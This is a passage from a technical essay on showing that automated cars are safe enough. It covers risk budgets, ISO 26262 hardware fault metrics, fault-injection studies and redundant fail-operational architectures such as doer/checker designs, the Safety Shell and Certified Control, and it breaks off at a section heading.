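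Blame also affects which crashes count. BMW excludes collisions that other road users cause and that the automated system cannot prevent. Koopman and Widen worry that companies will apply such exclusions too broadly. A robotaxi that often brakes for no reason might get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver, with the driver behind legally at fault every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want the system to do better than people both in the crashes it causes and in all crashes. BMW's exclusion is narrower than legal blame, because a crash that the car could have prevented by not braking needlessly would still count. But the limit will be too high unless BMW excludes the same kinds of crashes from the human statistics.

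Koopman proposes a set of separate limits, all of which the car must meet, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Besides positive risk balance, the limits include defensive driving, obeying road rules, no substantial increase in risk for any group, and no defects that would justify a recall. BMW's three injury levels already work this way on a small scale, and a developer could add a limit for each group of road users. Koopman also proposes that automated cars should not raise total transport deaths by drawing people away from buses and trains, but a developer has much less control over this. A reader of Koopman's essay replied that automated cars would let people make some journeys they could not make before, and that society has to weigh the value of these journeys against the added risk.

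### Listing the hazards

Once developers have a risk limit for the vehicle, they need a list of the hazards to divide it among. BMW's engineers search for dangerous combinations of traffic situation and vehicle behaviour in two ways. They model what the car should do and ask how each step could go wrong, and they systematically describe the traffic environment and look for dangerous situations in it.

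The engineers include only conditions that affect the consequences of an error, because including everything that could cause one would quickly make the number of situations unmanageable. Rain, for example, can make the sensors and brakes perform worse, which makes a collision more likely, but for this first assessment it doesn't change what happens when the car fails to brake. The engineers therefore leave rain out of the list and consider it later, when they test how often the car fails.

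### From the limit to a requirement

For a situation that arises suddenly, Werling and colleagues calculate the risk as follows:

injury rate = scenario rate × probability of the hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

The scenario rate is how many times per hour the situation occurs. Each probability applies only if the previous event has happened. Developers can estimate the scenario rate from data collected by customers' cars, the collision probability from simulations, and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations. They first assume that the car never reacts correctly, which sets the second factor to 1. If the resulting risk is too high, they work backwards to find how often the car can be allowed to fail.

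| | Falling tree, no reaction | Partly blocked lane, no reaction | Partly blocked lane, within its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario rate per hour | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻² |
| Probability of hazardous behaviour | 1 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability of a collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of an injury | 0.1 (severe) | 0.1 (fatal) | 0.1 (fatal) |
| Injury rate per hour | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

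In the falling-tree example, there is one report of a tree falling onto a German motorway in ten years, and the engineers cautiously assume one every five years. The tree endangers the automated car only if it falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead, so the resulting rate of severe injuries is only 0.4% of the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The engineers therefore accept the risk and write no requirement. They would have to reconsider if the reports left out most falling trees, because a hundred times as many would raise the rate from this one hazard to 40% of the human rate.

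By the same arithmetic, a situation as rare as a baby lying on the motorway would also need no requirement, but Mobileye's second principle would still require the car to stop. Whether engineers design a safeguard against a very rare hazard therefore depends on which criterion they use.

Automatic lane changing poses a different kind of hazard, because the car could swerve into a neighbouring vehicle at any time. The first two factors are now the share of driving time in which a wrong lane change could cause an accident and the number of wrong lane changes per hour. Werling and colleagues give no figures, but suppose there is a car alongside for a tenth of the time, half of the wrong lane changes made during that time end in a collision, and 1 in 100 of those collisions is fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car could make at most one wrong lane change every 500,000 hours. In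 BMW's example, the engineers consider the required rate unrealistic for the planned sensors and drop the feature.

Dropping a feature or narrowing the operational design domain often reduces risk more than any other measure. It can also tighten the risk limit, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain, and the system has to beat their record there.

Neither solution works for the partly blocked lane. Customers' cars meet it about once in every 50 hours of operation, so it is much too common to ignore. If the car never reacted, someone would die every 500 hours on average. The engineers give this hazard a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and solve the formula for the permitted probability of failure:

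10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The limit is 5 failures in 10 million encounters. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each using the system for 100 hours a year, would have about 200,000 encounters a year and, at this limit, one collision from such a failure every ten years. A single sensor channel is unlikely to be that reliable, so the engineers use three.

Engineers set the hazard's budget by judgement. In BMW's example, it is a tenth of the human rate for deaths, so ten hazards with the same budget would use up the whole rate even without a safety factor. The engineers can move budget between hazards later, when they know how well the system handles each, as long as the total stays below the limit. They also have to repeat the calculation for the other injury levels.

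### The same hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 uses similar information to assign a grade instead of a number. The partly blocked lane gets E2 for exposure, the class for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year. It gets C3 for controllability, because the stopped vehicle will not move out of the way and the person in the automated car is not watching the road. It gets S3 for severity, because the collision could kill someone. The standard's table assigns ASIL B to this combination. The engineers need both this grade, which governs how they develop the system, and the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which limits how often the finished system may fail to avoid the vehicle.

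The two methods can disagree because the ISO exposure class depends on how much the car is used. Someone who uses the system for 200 hours a year would meet a partly blocked lane about four times. A taxi that used it for 3,000 hours would meet one about 60 times, and this higher exposure would lead to a stricter ISO grade. The requirement under positive risk balance would stay the same, because the taxi's risk per hour is the same and human drivers would also face the situation more often. Werling and colleagues therefore find that the ISO grades become more cautious as annual use rises.

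A hazard's grade also doesn't depend on how many other hazards there are. A hundred hazards with a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour each would together allow ten times the human rate, even if each looked acceptable alone. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require developers to add up the risks, while UL 4600 strongly recommends it. Developers who want to claim a positive risk balance must add them up, because the claim is about total risk.

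### Hazards missing from the list

The total covers only the hazards on the list, and no known method can guarantee that the list is complete. A systematic search covers only the categories that the analysts thought of, and a test drive reveals only the hazards that arise during the drive. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. It tracked the front half, ignored the back half and crashed into it. An engineer could list "bus ahead" as a hazard and still not anticipate this failure.

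More test driving removes little of the risk if that risk comes from many different hazards that are each very rare. Suppose 10,000 unlisted hazards each occur once in 100 million hours. Together they occur once every 10,000 hours, so a million hours of test driving would reveal about 100 of them. Fixing all 100 would leave about 99% of the original risk. Koopman and Widen say that ISO 21448 nevertheless assumes developers can find enough of the hazards to reach an acceptable risk before release. They prefer UL 4600, which allows for the possibility that considerable uncertainty may remain and requires developers to keep looking for new hazards in operation.

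Developers can still estimate what they have missed from how often they find something new. If they found 100 new hazards in the latest million hours of testing, they should expect to find about one more every 10,000 hours, and they can set aside part of the risk limit for these. The estimate depends on the roads staying the same, but Werling and colleagues point out that automated cars may themselves change how often dangerous situations arise.

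## Showing that hardware faults are rare, detected or contained

Each hazard's share of the risk limit has to cover every cause, including hardware failures. Engineers are better prepared for these than for perception errors or software defects, because the electronics industry has counted component failures for decades. They use these counts to argue that dangerous failures are rare enough, after allowing for faults that monitoring catches in time and backups that take over.

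### What breaks and how

| Part | Example of a fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The image stream loses frames | The car reacts late to a stopped vehicle |
| Lidar or radar | A knock shifts the sensor in its mounting | Objects appear to be in the wrong lane |
| Computer | A bit flips in the processor | A calculation goes wrong, or the program crashes |
| Power supply | The voltage drops | Several computers and sensors shut down together |
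| Network | Messages arrive late or not at all | The brakes do not receive a request |
| Brakes | A pump motor fails | The car needs a longer distance to stop |
| Steering | The motor's control chip passes too much current | The steering moves on its own |

A hardware fault may be transient, as when a logic gate produces a wrong value for one clock cycle, or permanent, as when the gate gets stuck at one value (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). Either kind can also be latent, meaning that it has no effect until something else goes wrong. For example, a standby computer may have been broken for weeks before the main computer fails and the car needs it.

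The hardest faults to deal with cause silent data corruption, in which a computer produces wrong output without raising an alarm. A simple timer can detect when a computer crashes and stops responding, but not when it keeps running and wrongly reports an empty lane, so the car drives on. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and Alibaba have all found such corruption in their data centres.

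Detecting a fault only helps if the car can respond before the fault causes harm. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains the ISO 26262 rule that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time the fault takes to become dangerous. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 8 m during a half-second check.

### How ISO 26262 puts a number on hardware

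Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. ISO 26262 applies its failure-rate targets to safety goals, which are top-level requirements such as "the steering must not move on its own". At ASIL D, the strictest grade, hardware faults should violate the goal at a rate below 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, according to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016). The target is 100 FIT at ASIL C, and the same figure is only recommended at ASIL B. The rate is an average over the system's operating life, which In Compliance puts at 9,500 hours for a typical car.

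The calculation starts with failure rates for individual components, which engineers look up in handbooks. They combine the rates in a fault tree, a diagram with the dangerous event at the top and its possible causes below. *In Compliance* uses a warning circuit with two lamps as an example. The warning fails if a resistor breaks, a capacitor short-circuits, or both lamps burn out. Engineers add the probabilities of causes that are each sufficient and multiply those of causes that must occur together. The result for this circuit is about 5 FIT.

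Most safety-related parts also have monitoring, and engineers have to estimate what share of a part's faults it catches. This share is the diagnostic coverage. In Compliance's main example is an electric power steering system whose motor control chip fails at 28 FIT. A check compares the motor current with what the controller requested and cuts the power if the current is implausibly high. With a coverage of 90%, the rate of faults that get past the check is

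28 FIT × (1 − 0.90) = 2.8 FIT,

so this one chip takes up more than a quarter of the ASIL D target. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check itself has broken, which is so unlikely that it contributes just 0.02% of the chip's total. Nearly everything therefore depends on the 90%, and that figure comes from guidance in the standard, not from tests on this steering system.

A developer could meet the target with very reliable parts and hardly any monitoring. ISO (2018) therefore also requires two ratios that measure how well the design handles the faults that do occur. The single-point fault metric is

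1 − (rate of faults that can violate the goal on their own) / (rate of all safety-related faults),

where the upper rate includes whatever gets past the monitoring. ISO 26262 sets targets of 90% at ASIL B and 99% at ASIL D. The latent-fault metric applies to the remaining faults and measures how many of them would come to light before a second fault makes them dangerous.

The TCAN1164-Q1 is a chip that connects a controller to the car's data network. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates its safety-related faults at 19.08 FIT in total, of which 3.67 FIT could violate a safety goal undetected. The second figure is well below 10 FIT, but the single-point fault metric is only about 81%, too low even for ASIL B. A carmaker using the chip for a critical function needs to add checks around it.

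### A standby computer and a shared power supply

This example, with invented numbers, shows which failures use up the ASIL D target. A car has a main computer and a standby, and each fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Monitoring detects 99% of the main computer's failures, and the standby then stops the car within 10 seconds. Both computers depend on one power supply, which fails at 10⁻⁸ per hour. As a cautious assumption, every undetected failure of the main computer produces dangerous output.

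| Dangerous event | Calculation | Rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misses wrong output from the main computer | 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 times |
| The standby fails during the 10-second stop | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10/3,600 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003% |
| The shared power supply fails | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| The standby had already failed, with a test every hour | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5% |
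| The standby had already failed, with no tests in 9,500 hours | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 4,750 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 50 times |

The last two rows are alternatives. They use half the time between tests because a fault can occur at any point in that period, so on average the standby has been broken for half of it.

Adding a second standby would hardly help, because the car would still not switch over when monitoring misses a wrong output. Monitoring coverage would have to rise from 99% to 99.9% just to bring that row down to the target, and that would leave no allowance for other faults. Testing the standby at every start takes little effort and reduces its contribution by a factor of nearly 10,000. The power supply needs a different remedy, such as a separate supply for each computer. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) recommends grouping parts by the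 resources they share, since one fault can affect the whole group.

An ordinary fault tree has trouble with standby systems because it ignores the order of events. The car is in danger if the monitoring breaks before the main computer, but it may not matter if the monitoring breaks after the standby has taken over. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) worked with BMW on trees that include order, as well as parts that seldom fail until the car switches them on. Their largest trees had about 300 elements, and they could calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the failure rate within minutes. They describe both the designs and the failure rates as examples only.

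Meeting the ASIL D target does not by itself show that a car is safe enough. In Werling and colleagues' example, human drivers cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If every violation of one ASIL D goal killed someone, hardware that only just met the target would cause as many deaths per hour as human drivers do, and a car has several safety goals. Many violations would harm nobody, so developers have to multiply the violation rate by the probabilities of a collision and an injury, as they do for other hazards. Schildbach considers the standard's rates generally too high for automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems do far better than their targets. A developer who relies on this margin needs field data to prove it.

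### Injecting faults on purpose

Engineers can test their assumptions about coverage through fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and recording what happens. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in simulators with driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. In 2,400 runs of NVIDIA's software, they flipped one or two random bits in the output of an instruction on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the neural networks. About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. The car never left its lane or came within a metre of an obstacle in these runs.

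Most of these faults did no harm because the software recalculates everything from new sensor data many times a second, so one wrong result rarely lasts long enough to affect the car's motion. Filters combine each measurement with earlier ones, and the controller smooths out sudden changes in its commands. The car also usually has enough space around it that a small error does no harm. Longer faults were more dangerous. In Baidu's software, 20 consecutive wrong throttle values were enough to create a hazard.

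Zero hazards in 2,400 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hazard rate of up to about 1 in 800. If the processor suffers such faults at 10⁻⁵ per hour, as in the invented example, dangerous faults could still occur at up to 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, slightly above the ASIL D target. Even this estimate assumes that three simulated motorway scenarios represent real driving.

Jha and colleagues then searched for the harmful faults. They listed 98,400 combinations of a moment in a drive and a wrong value for one of the software's outputs, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Instead, they trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the software's variables influence one another, to predict the car's speed and position just after a fault. They called a fault critical if the car could have stopped in time without it but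 not with it. The search found 561 critical faults in less than four hours. When they injected these in the simulator, 460 caused hazards, all in 68 of 7,200 moments. In one scenario, the dangerous moments were when a pedestrian first appeared in the software's model of the road and when the car started to brake.

The faults were hard to find by chance because the wrong value had to occur at a dangerous moment. Jha and colleagues set the outputs to extreme values themselves, without showing that a broken chip would produce those values. The 82% success rate therefore measures how good the search was, not how likely a hardware fault is to hurt someone.

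In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with faults closer to the hardware. They studied OpenPilot, a Level 2 assistance system, and flipped two bits in the memory that holds its neural network's weights. Such a fault persists because the computer reuses the corrupted weights for successive images. A modern system of this kind has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits. Flipping random pairs caused no collisions in simulation. When they selected the most damaging bits and flipped them at a dangerous moment, 85.5% of 400 runs ended in a collision.

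The experiment used double flips because standard error-correcting memory repairs single ones. This memory can normally detect a double flip but not repair it. A car that responded to a detected double flip by reloading the network or switching to a backup might avoid many of these collisions, so the experiment is a good argument for acting on memory alarms.

Tests on real computers can also reveal delays that a pure simulation leaves out. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected a driving simulator to NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers that ran the driving software. They dropped camera frames at different rates and counted how often the car completed its manoeuvre.

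| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The same camera fault is almost harmless when the vehicle is following another car but makes nearly half of overtaking attempts fail. A single coverage figure for the camera would not show this difference. Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests, and estimate that this makes preparation 72 times faster. The generated tests reproduced the trend but somewhat overestimated the success rate in the worst case, giving 62.3% for overtaking with 10% of frames lost.

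For a safety case, random fault injection is a better way than targeted search to estimate how often faults are dangerous, provided that the tests resemble real faults and real driving. Targeted search helps engineers decide where to add monitoring. Engineers also need to test the whole chain from sensor to brakes, because tests of isolated components can miss how errors spread (*Argus*, 2025).

### Catching silent errors

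Fault-injection tools often flip a single bit, but broken chips can corrupt values in other ways. Tung and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, simulated permanent faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU. Their 63 small test programs produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption in more than three million hours of simulator time. Half of the wrong values were zeros. Of the other bit errors that left a plausible number, fewer than 40% involved a single bit.

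Programmers sometimes screen for hardware errors by looking for infinities and for the special code that marks an invalid number. In this experiment, only about 1% of the corrupted values would have triggered such a check. A value corrupted to zero would pass, and in an object detector's output a zero could mean that nothing is there. The simulated chip was a data-centre GPU, so the percentages may differ for a car's computer, but the result is a good reason not to claim high coverage from this check alone.

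Running every calculation twice and comparing the results would catch far more errors, but it would double the computation. Less demanding checks use mathematical relationships that a correct result must satisfy. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes one for the whole-number arithmetic that many neural networks use. In one set of trials on a data-centre GPU, it repaired 59 errors exactly and recalculated one that it could not safely repair. Another method, TR-ABFT, detected none of 10 errors that were confined to a single row of the result. Because a check can work very well on one error pattern and miss another entirely, developers should test it by injecting the patterns that their own chip produces.

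Engineers can also check the final output, whatever caused the error. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that compares the position of each detected object with raw lidar measurements and checks whether its movement is physically possible. It aims to catch position errors of about 1 m and speed errors of about 3 m/s, which are large enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb or make a walking person seem to stand still. The monitor is simple enough to run on a small safety-certified processor. It catches only some errors, and is less effective when an object appears too close. Buerkle and colleagues consider these errors harmless because they make the car drive more cautiously, but a car that brakes hard in response can be hit from behind.

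### What failure-rate databases cannot show

A handbook can only list failure rates for parts that have been in use for a while. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the American road safety regulator, warns that such data often do not exist for new automotive electronics. Engineers then have to estimate the rates, and people are bad at judging the probability of rare events. In Compliance notes that the available figures vary widely even for established parts.

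Testing cannot fill this gap quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a new computer fails dangerously at less than 10⁻⁸ per hour, a developer would need about 300 million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each used the system for 100 hours a year would take 30 years to accumulate them. Manufacturers can speed up ageing with heat and vibration, but they then have to assume that the same faults would occur in normal use.

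The usual calculation also assumes that a part fails at the same rate throughout its life. *SISSA* (2024) contrasts this with the "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first, level off and rise again as parts wear out. The assumption is reasonable for the flat middle of the curve. But a robotaxi that drives 3,000 hours a year passes 9,500 hours, the typical lifetime given by In Compliance, in a little over three years. Its operator needs evidence that the parts last longer, or a schedule for replacing them.

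Driving computers are also too complex for engineers to analyse gate by gate. According to Schildbach, the supplier of a controller may state one failure rate for the whole unit, for example 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT of an ASIL D target for everything else. The carmaker depends on the supplier's estimate of coverage, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) points out that testing every possible fault would be far too expensive. The carmaker can at least ask which faults the supplier injected and recalculate the total failure rate with a lower coverage. If the safety argument fails when coverage drops from 99% to 97%, the carmaker needs better evidence or an independent backup.

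### Why software has no failure rate

No handbook lists failure rates for software, because a defect causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Duplicating a program helps much less than duplicating a computer, since identical copies contain the same defects. Schildbach also cites experiments in which even independent teams tended to make the same errors.

Developers therefore base their argument on how they reviewed the requirements, which coding rules they followed and how thoroughly they tested the software. The aviation industry does the same under its software standard, DO-178C, which does not accept calculated reliability figures and requires more checks where a failure would be more serious. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) points out that such work can improve software without demonstrating any particular failure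 rate. Nobody has shown that software developed to ASIL D fails less than once in 100 million hours.

Leaving software out of the fault tree can lead engineers to fix the wrong part. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a system in which software and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part fails with a probability of 10⁻², and the third part with 10⁻⁵. If the engineers enter an implausibly low figure for the software, say 10⁻⁹, the backed-up pair seems almost perfect and they work on the third part. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the pair fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, which makes it ten times as likely to fail as the third part.

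A sensible precaution is to calculate the tree with several values for the software, including pessimistic ones. If the total is acceptable only when the software is nearly perfect, the engineers should add a safeguard that does not depend on the software, such as a simple limit on steering force.

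## Keeping the vehicle safe after a failure

A faulty function can switch itself off if an attentive driver is there to take over. Without one, switching off leaves a moving car that nobody is steering, and a limit on steering force does not solve this problem. Braking gently to a stop from 60 km/h, at 3 m/s², takes more than five seconds and about 46 m. Throughout that time, the system has to keep the car in its lane and monitor the road ahead. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can keep driving safely for a limited time after a part has failed.

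*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that carmakers can give the brakes and steering enough backup to handle most faults, though not a flat tyre. The harder problem is the sensors and computers used to plan the car's path.

### From a fault to a standstill

After detecting a failure, the car has to determine which parts still work, restrict its driving or switch to a backup, and then reach a minimal risk condition. Slowing down is sometimes enough for a while. If a failed sensor halves the distance at which the car reliably detects obstacles, the car has to slow to about 70% of its previous speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

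*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete set of steps for keeping a car safe after a failure. The car has a main channel and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors and network, and its mode depends on what has failed. As a last resort, a supervisor program on the main computer can apply the brakes.

| Mode | What has failed | What the car does |
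|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | Drives normally |
| Detour | The safety channel | Drives to the nearest repair shop on the main channel |
| Comfort stop | Part of the main channel | Pulls over gently on the safety channel |
| Safe stop | The main channel's supervisor or network | Cuts power to the main control computer, then pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
| Emergency stop | The safety channel and part of the main channel | Brakes as hard as it can without using any sensors |

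In the paper's example of successive failures, a sensor fails, and then the program that monitors it fails before reporting the fault. The supervisor detects this and shuts down that part of the main channel, and the safety channel begins a comfort stop. When the safety controller also fails, the supervisor brakes blindly. The car also makes a comfort stop if it is leaving its operational design domain, even if nothing has failed.

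### What a proof of the switching logic covers

Nobody can test every order in which these faults might occur, so Fu and colleagues described each component as a state machine, a list of the conditions it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program then checked every combination of conditions the model could reach, more than a billion in the final version. It proved that the model met five requirements, including that the system never gets stuck and that exactly one working component controls the car at any time.

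An early version of the design got stuck. The safety controller filled the main network with messages about a broken sensor, then failed too. The main computer tried to start a detour, but the network was too full to accept its command. The program found this only after running for more than ten days with the network's buffer set to hold three messages. The same design had passed when the buffer could hold only one or two. The method was worth the effort because a test driver would have been very unlikely to come across this sequence.

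However, the proof assumes that monitoring detects every fault, that the power supply and the second network never fail, and that the car changes mode instantly. The model also allows only combinations of faults that leave some mode available, and it treats the car as safe as soon as a safe stop or an emergency stop begins. Missed faults and the shared power supply, which the proof assumes are not a problem, were among the largest risks in the earlier example of a main computer and a standby. A safety case can cite the proof as evidence that the switching logic is correct, but it needs other evidence for monitoring and power.

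### Where to stop

Stopping in the lane takes the least time and needs the least working equipment. It suits BMW's system reasonably well because traffic in a jam is slow. Törngren and colleagues warn that simply stopping could be very risky in the left lane of a fast motorway or in a tunnel, and stopping on a railway crossing would be worse.

Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to detect vehicles beside and behind it, may have to cross several lanes, and needs a free shoulder. Fu and colleagues cite an estimate that finding a safe place could take several minutes. Finishing the trip or driving to a workshop doesn't block traffic, but the car drives for longer without a backup.

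The extra driving time may add little risk. Suppose the remaining channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the rate in the earlier computer example. The chance of a second failure is about 0.03 in a million during a ten-second stop, 0.8 in a million during a five-minute search for a shoulder, and 3 in a million during a 20-minute drive to a workshop. If one in 1,000 stops in a fast lane led to a rear-end crash, searching for the shoulder would be far safer than stopping at once.

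This reasoning does not hold if the cause of the first failure is still present. A voltage drop that shut down one computer may shut down the other a minute later, and heavy spray that blinds the camera may soon affect the lidar. A developer who wants the car to keep driving therefore has to show that the car can distinguish an isolated fault from a spreading one, or have it stop early when it can't.

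### Who decides when channels disagree

An exact copy of the main channel can take over if a chip breaks, but it makes the same perception errors. Those errors are the more common problem, at least in test cars. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann et al., 2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ended early, that companies reported to California for 2021. Performance insufficiencies, which include perception errors, caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The backup should therefore work differently from the main channel, but then the two will often disagree, even when both are driving safely.

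Voting can settle disagreements between channels on yes-or-no questions. In BMW's three-channel example, an error in one channel can neither prevent a necessary emergency stop nor cause a needless one. Voting can fail when the channels propose different maneuvers. If one channel plans to pass a stopped vehicle on the left, another plans to pass it on the right, and the third plans to brake, there is no majority, and averaging the first two paths would steer the car into the stopped vehicle.

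The simplest alternative is a main path and a fallback path, with a switch that reacts to alarms. If the main computer crashes, the fallback takes over. This doesn't help when the main computer is running normally but has overlooked a pedestrian, because nothing triggers an alarm.

In a doer/checker design, the doer plans a path and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, a fallback takes control, often by just braking hard. The doer cannot override the checker, so a false detection in the checker's sensor data can stop the car unnecessarily. If the checker relies on the doer's model of the road, it also cannot detect an object missing from that model. Many designs therefore give the checker separate sensors.

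Mobileye's version has a primary, a guardian and a fallback. The primary and the fallback each compute an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether the primary's answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if it passes and otherwise uses the fallback's answer without a further check. The result is wrong only if two of the three fail together. Either the guardian accepts a wrong answer from the primary, or it rejects the primary's answer, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong too. If each part fails once in 1,000 times, the system fails about three times in a million, the same rate as a majority vote. Mobileye states this result only for independent failures, and the assumption of independence needs its own evidence.

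*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) uses two or more complete channels, each able to continue the journey. It compares every channel's planned path with every channel's model of the road. For each path, a program called the arbiter calculates how long the car can follow it before only an emergency manoeuvre would avoid the danger. The arbiter normally uses the preferred channel, switches to another if danger approaches, and brakes hard if no channel has a safe plan.

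The arbiter waits briefly before switching channels. In one simulated test, the main channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel correctly detected that the person was about to cross. The car had 1.6 seconds left before it would need to brake hard, so the arbiter waited in case the main channel corrected itself. With 1.5 seconds left, it switched to the second channel, and the car continued safely. Waiting avoids needless switching when the alarm comes from a brief false detection, but it uses up part of the safety margin when the alarm is real.

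### The Safety Shell in simulation

Hanselaar and colleagues compared their design with four others in ten kinds of simulated test, at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. One of these four lets the planner use only space that is free in both of two road models. Another checks a single planner against three road models. The table gives the results when channels failed to detect a pedestrian in the lane or an oncoming vehicle at a junction.

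| Design | Crashes, one channel misses | Trips completed | Crashes, two channels miss | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Doer/checker with emergency braking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Three road models, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

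When only one channel missed the object, every design with a second channel avoided the crash, but only some let the car continue afterwards. The shared-free-space design did as well as the two-channel Safety Shell in this case, but it had to stop when the planner itself produced a dangerous path, while the Safety Shell switched planners. When the second channel falsely detected a pedestrian, the doer/checker car braked at 8 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres, while the Safety Shell car braked at 0.2 m/s² and kept going.

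The results for two simultaneous misses are weaker evidence for the Safety Shell than they seem, because the researchers set up the third channel to always detect the object. The tests show the value of a channel that does not share the error, but they don't measure how often real channels share one. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, and they call it a fallacy to extend their results to all driving.

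More channels also mean more switching logic. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, points out that handovers between redundant systems have their own failure modes, which research on driving algorithms tends to neglect. The deadlock on the full network was a failure of this kind. A developer who adopts the Safety Shell has to treat the arbiter as safety-critical, because a mistake there can put the wrong channel in control even when every channel is working.

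### How much a checker has to understand

Engineers like simple checkers because they can verify them thoroughly. Formal verification takes a lot of work even for small programs. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, reports that the proof for seL4, an operating-system core with about 10,000 lines of code, took 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody could do the same for a large neural network, which has no precise specification to check against.

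Chow and colleagues argue that a checker should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is real danger, and prevent collisions in a wide range of normal conditions, but that a conventional checker cannot do all three. Their example is a lidar checker in falling snow. If it brakes whenever 10% of the laser points show something close, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. It can still miss a motorcycle, which may cover less than 10% of the points, and raising the threshold to 90% would make it miss much more. A program that filters out the snow could do better, but it would be too complex to verify.

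A safety checker can be worth having even if it is flawed. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback layer to a planner that had learned to drive from data. The layer rejected paths that left the road or came too close to other road users. In simulation, it cut collisions by 95%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. In a safety case, the developer would have to count the crashes that hesitant driving causes as well as those the layer prevents.

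Certified Control tries to avoid the dilemma by having the complex main system find the evidence that a path is clear, so that the simple checker only has to verify it. To drive straight ahead, the main system has to submit lidar points that lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the whole lane densely enough. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The main system can leave out points reflected by snowflakes, but the sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the main system cannot invent points behind a solid object.

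This would suit the partly blocked lane, because the protruding corner would leave a gap in the lidar points even if the main system had failed to recognise a vehicle. But the evidence only covers what is in the lane now, not whether a pedestrian on the kerb will stay there, and the checker still relies on the sensors. Chow and colleagues tested the lidar check on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to simulate snow. This shows that the idea can work, but not how often it would fail on a motorway.

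### The Connected Dependability Cage

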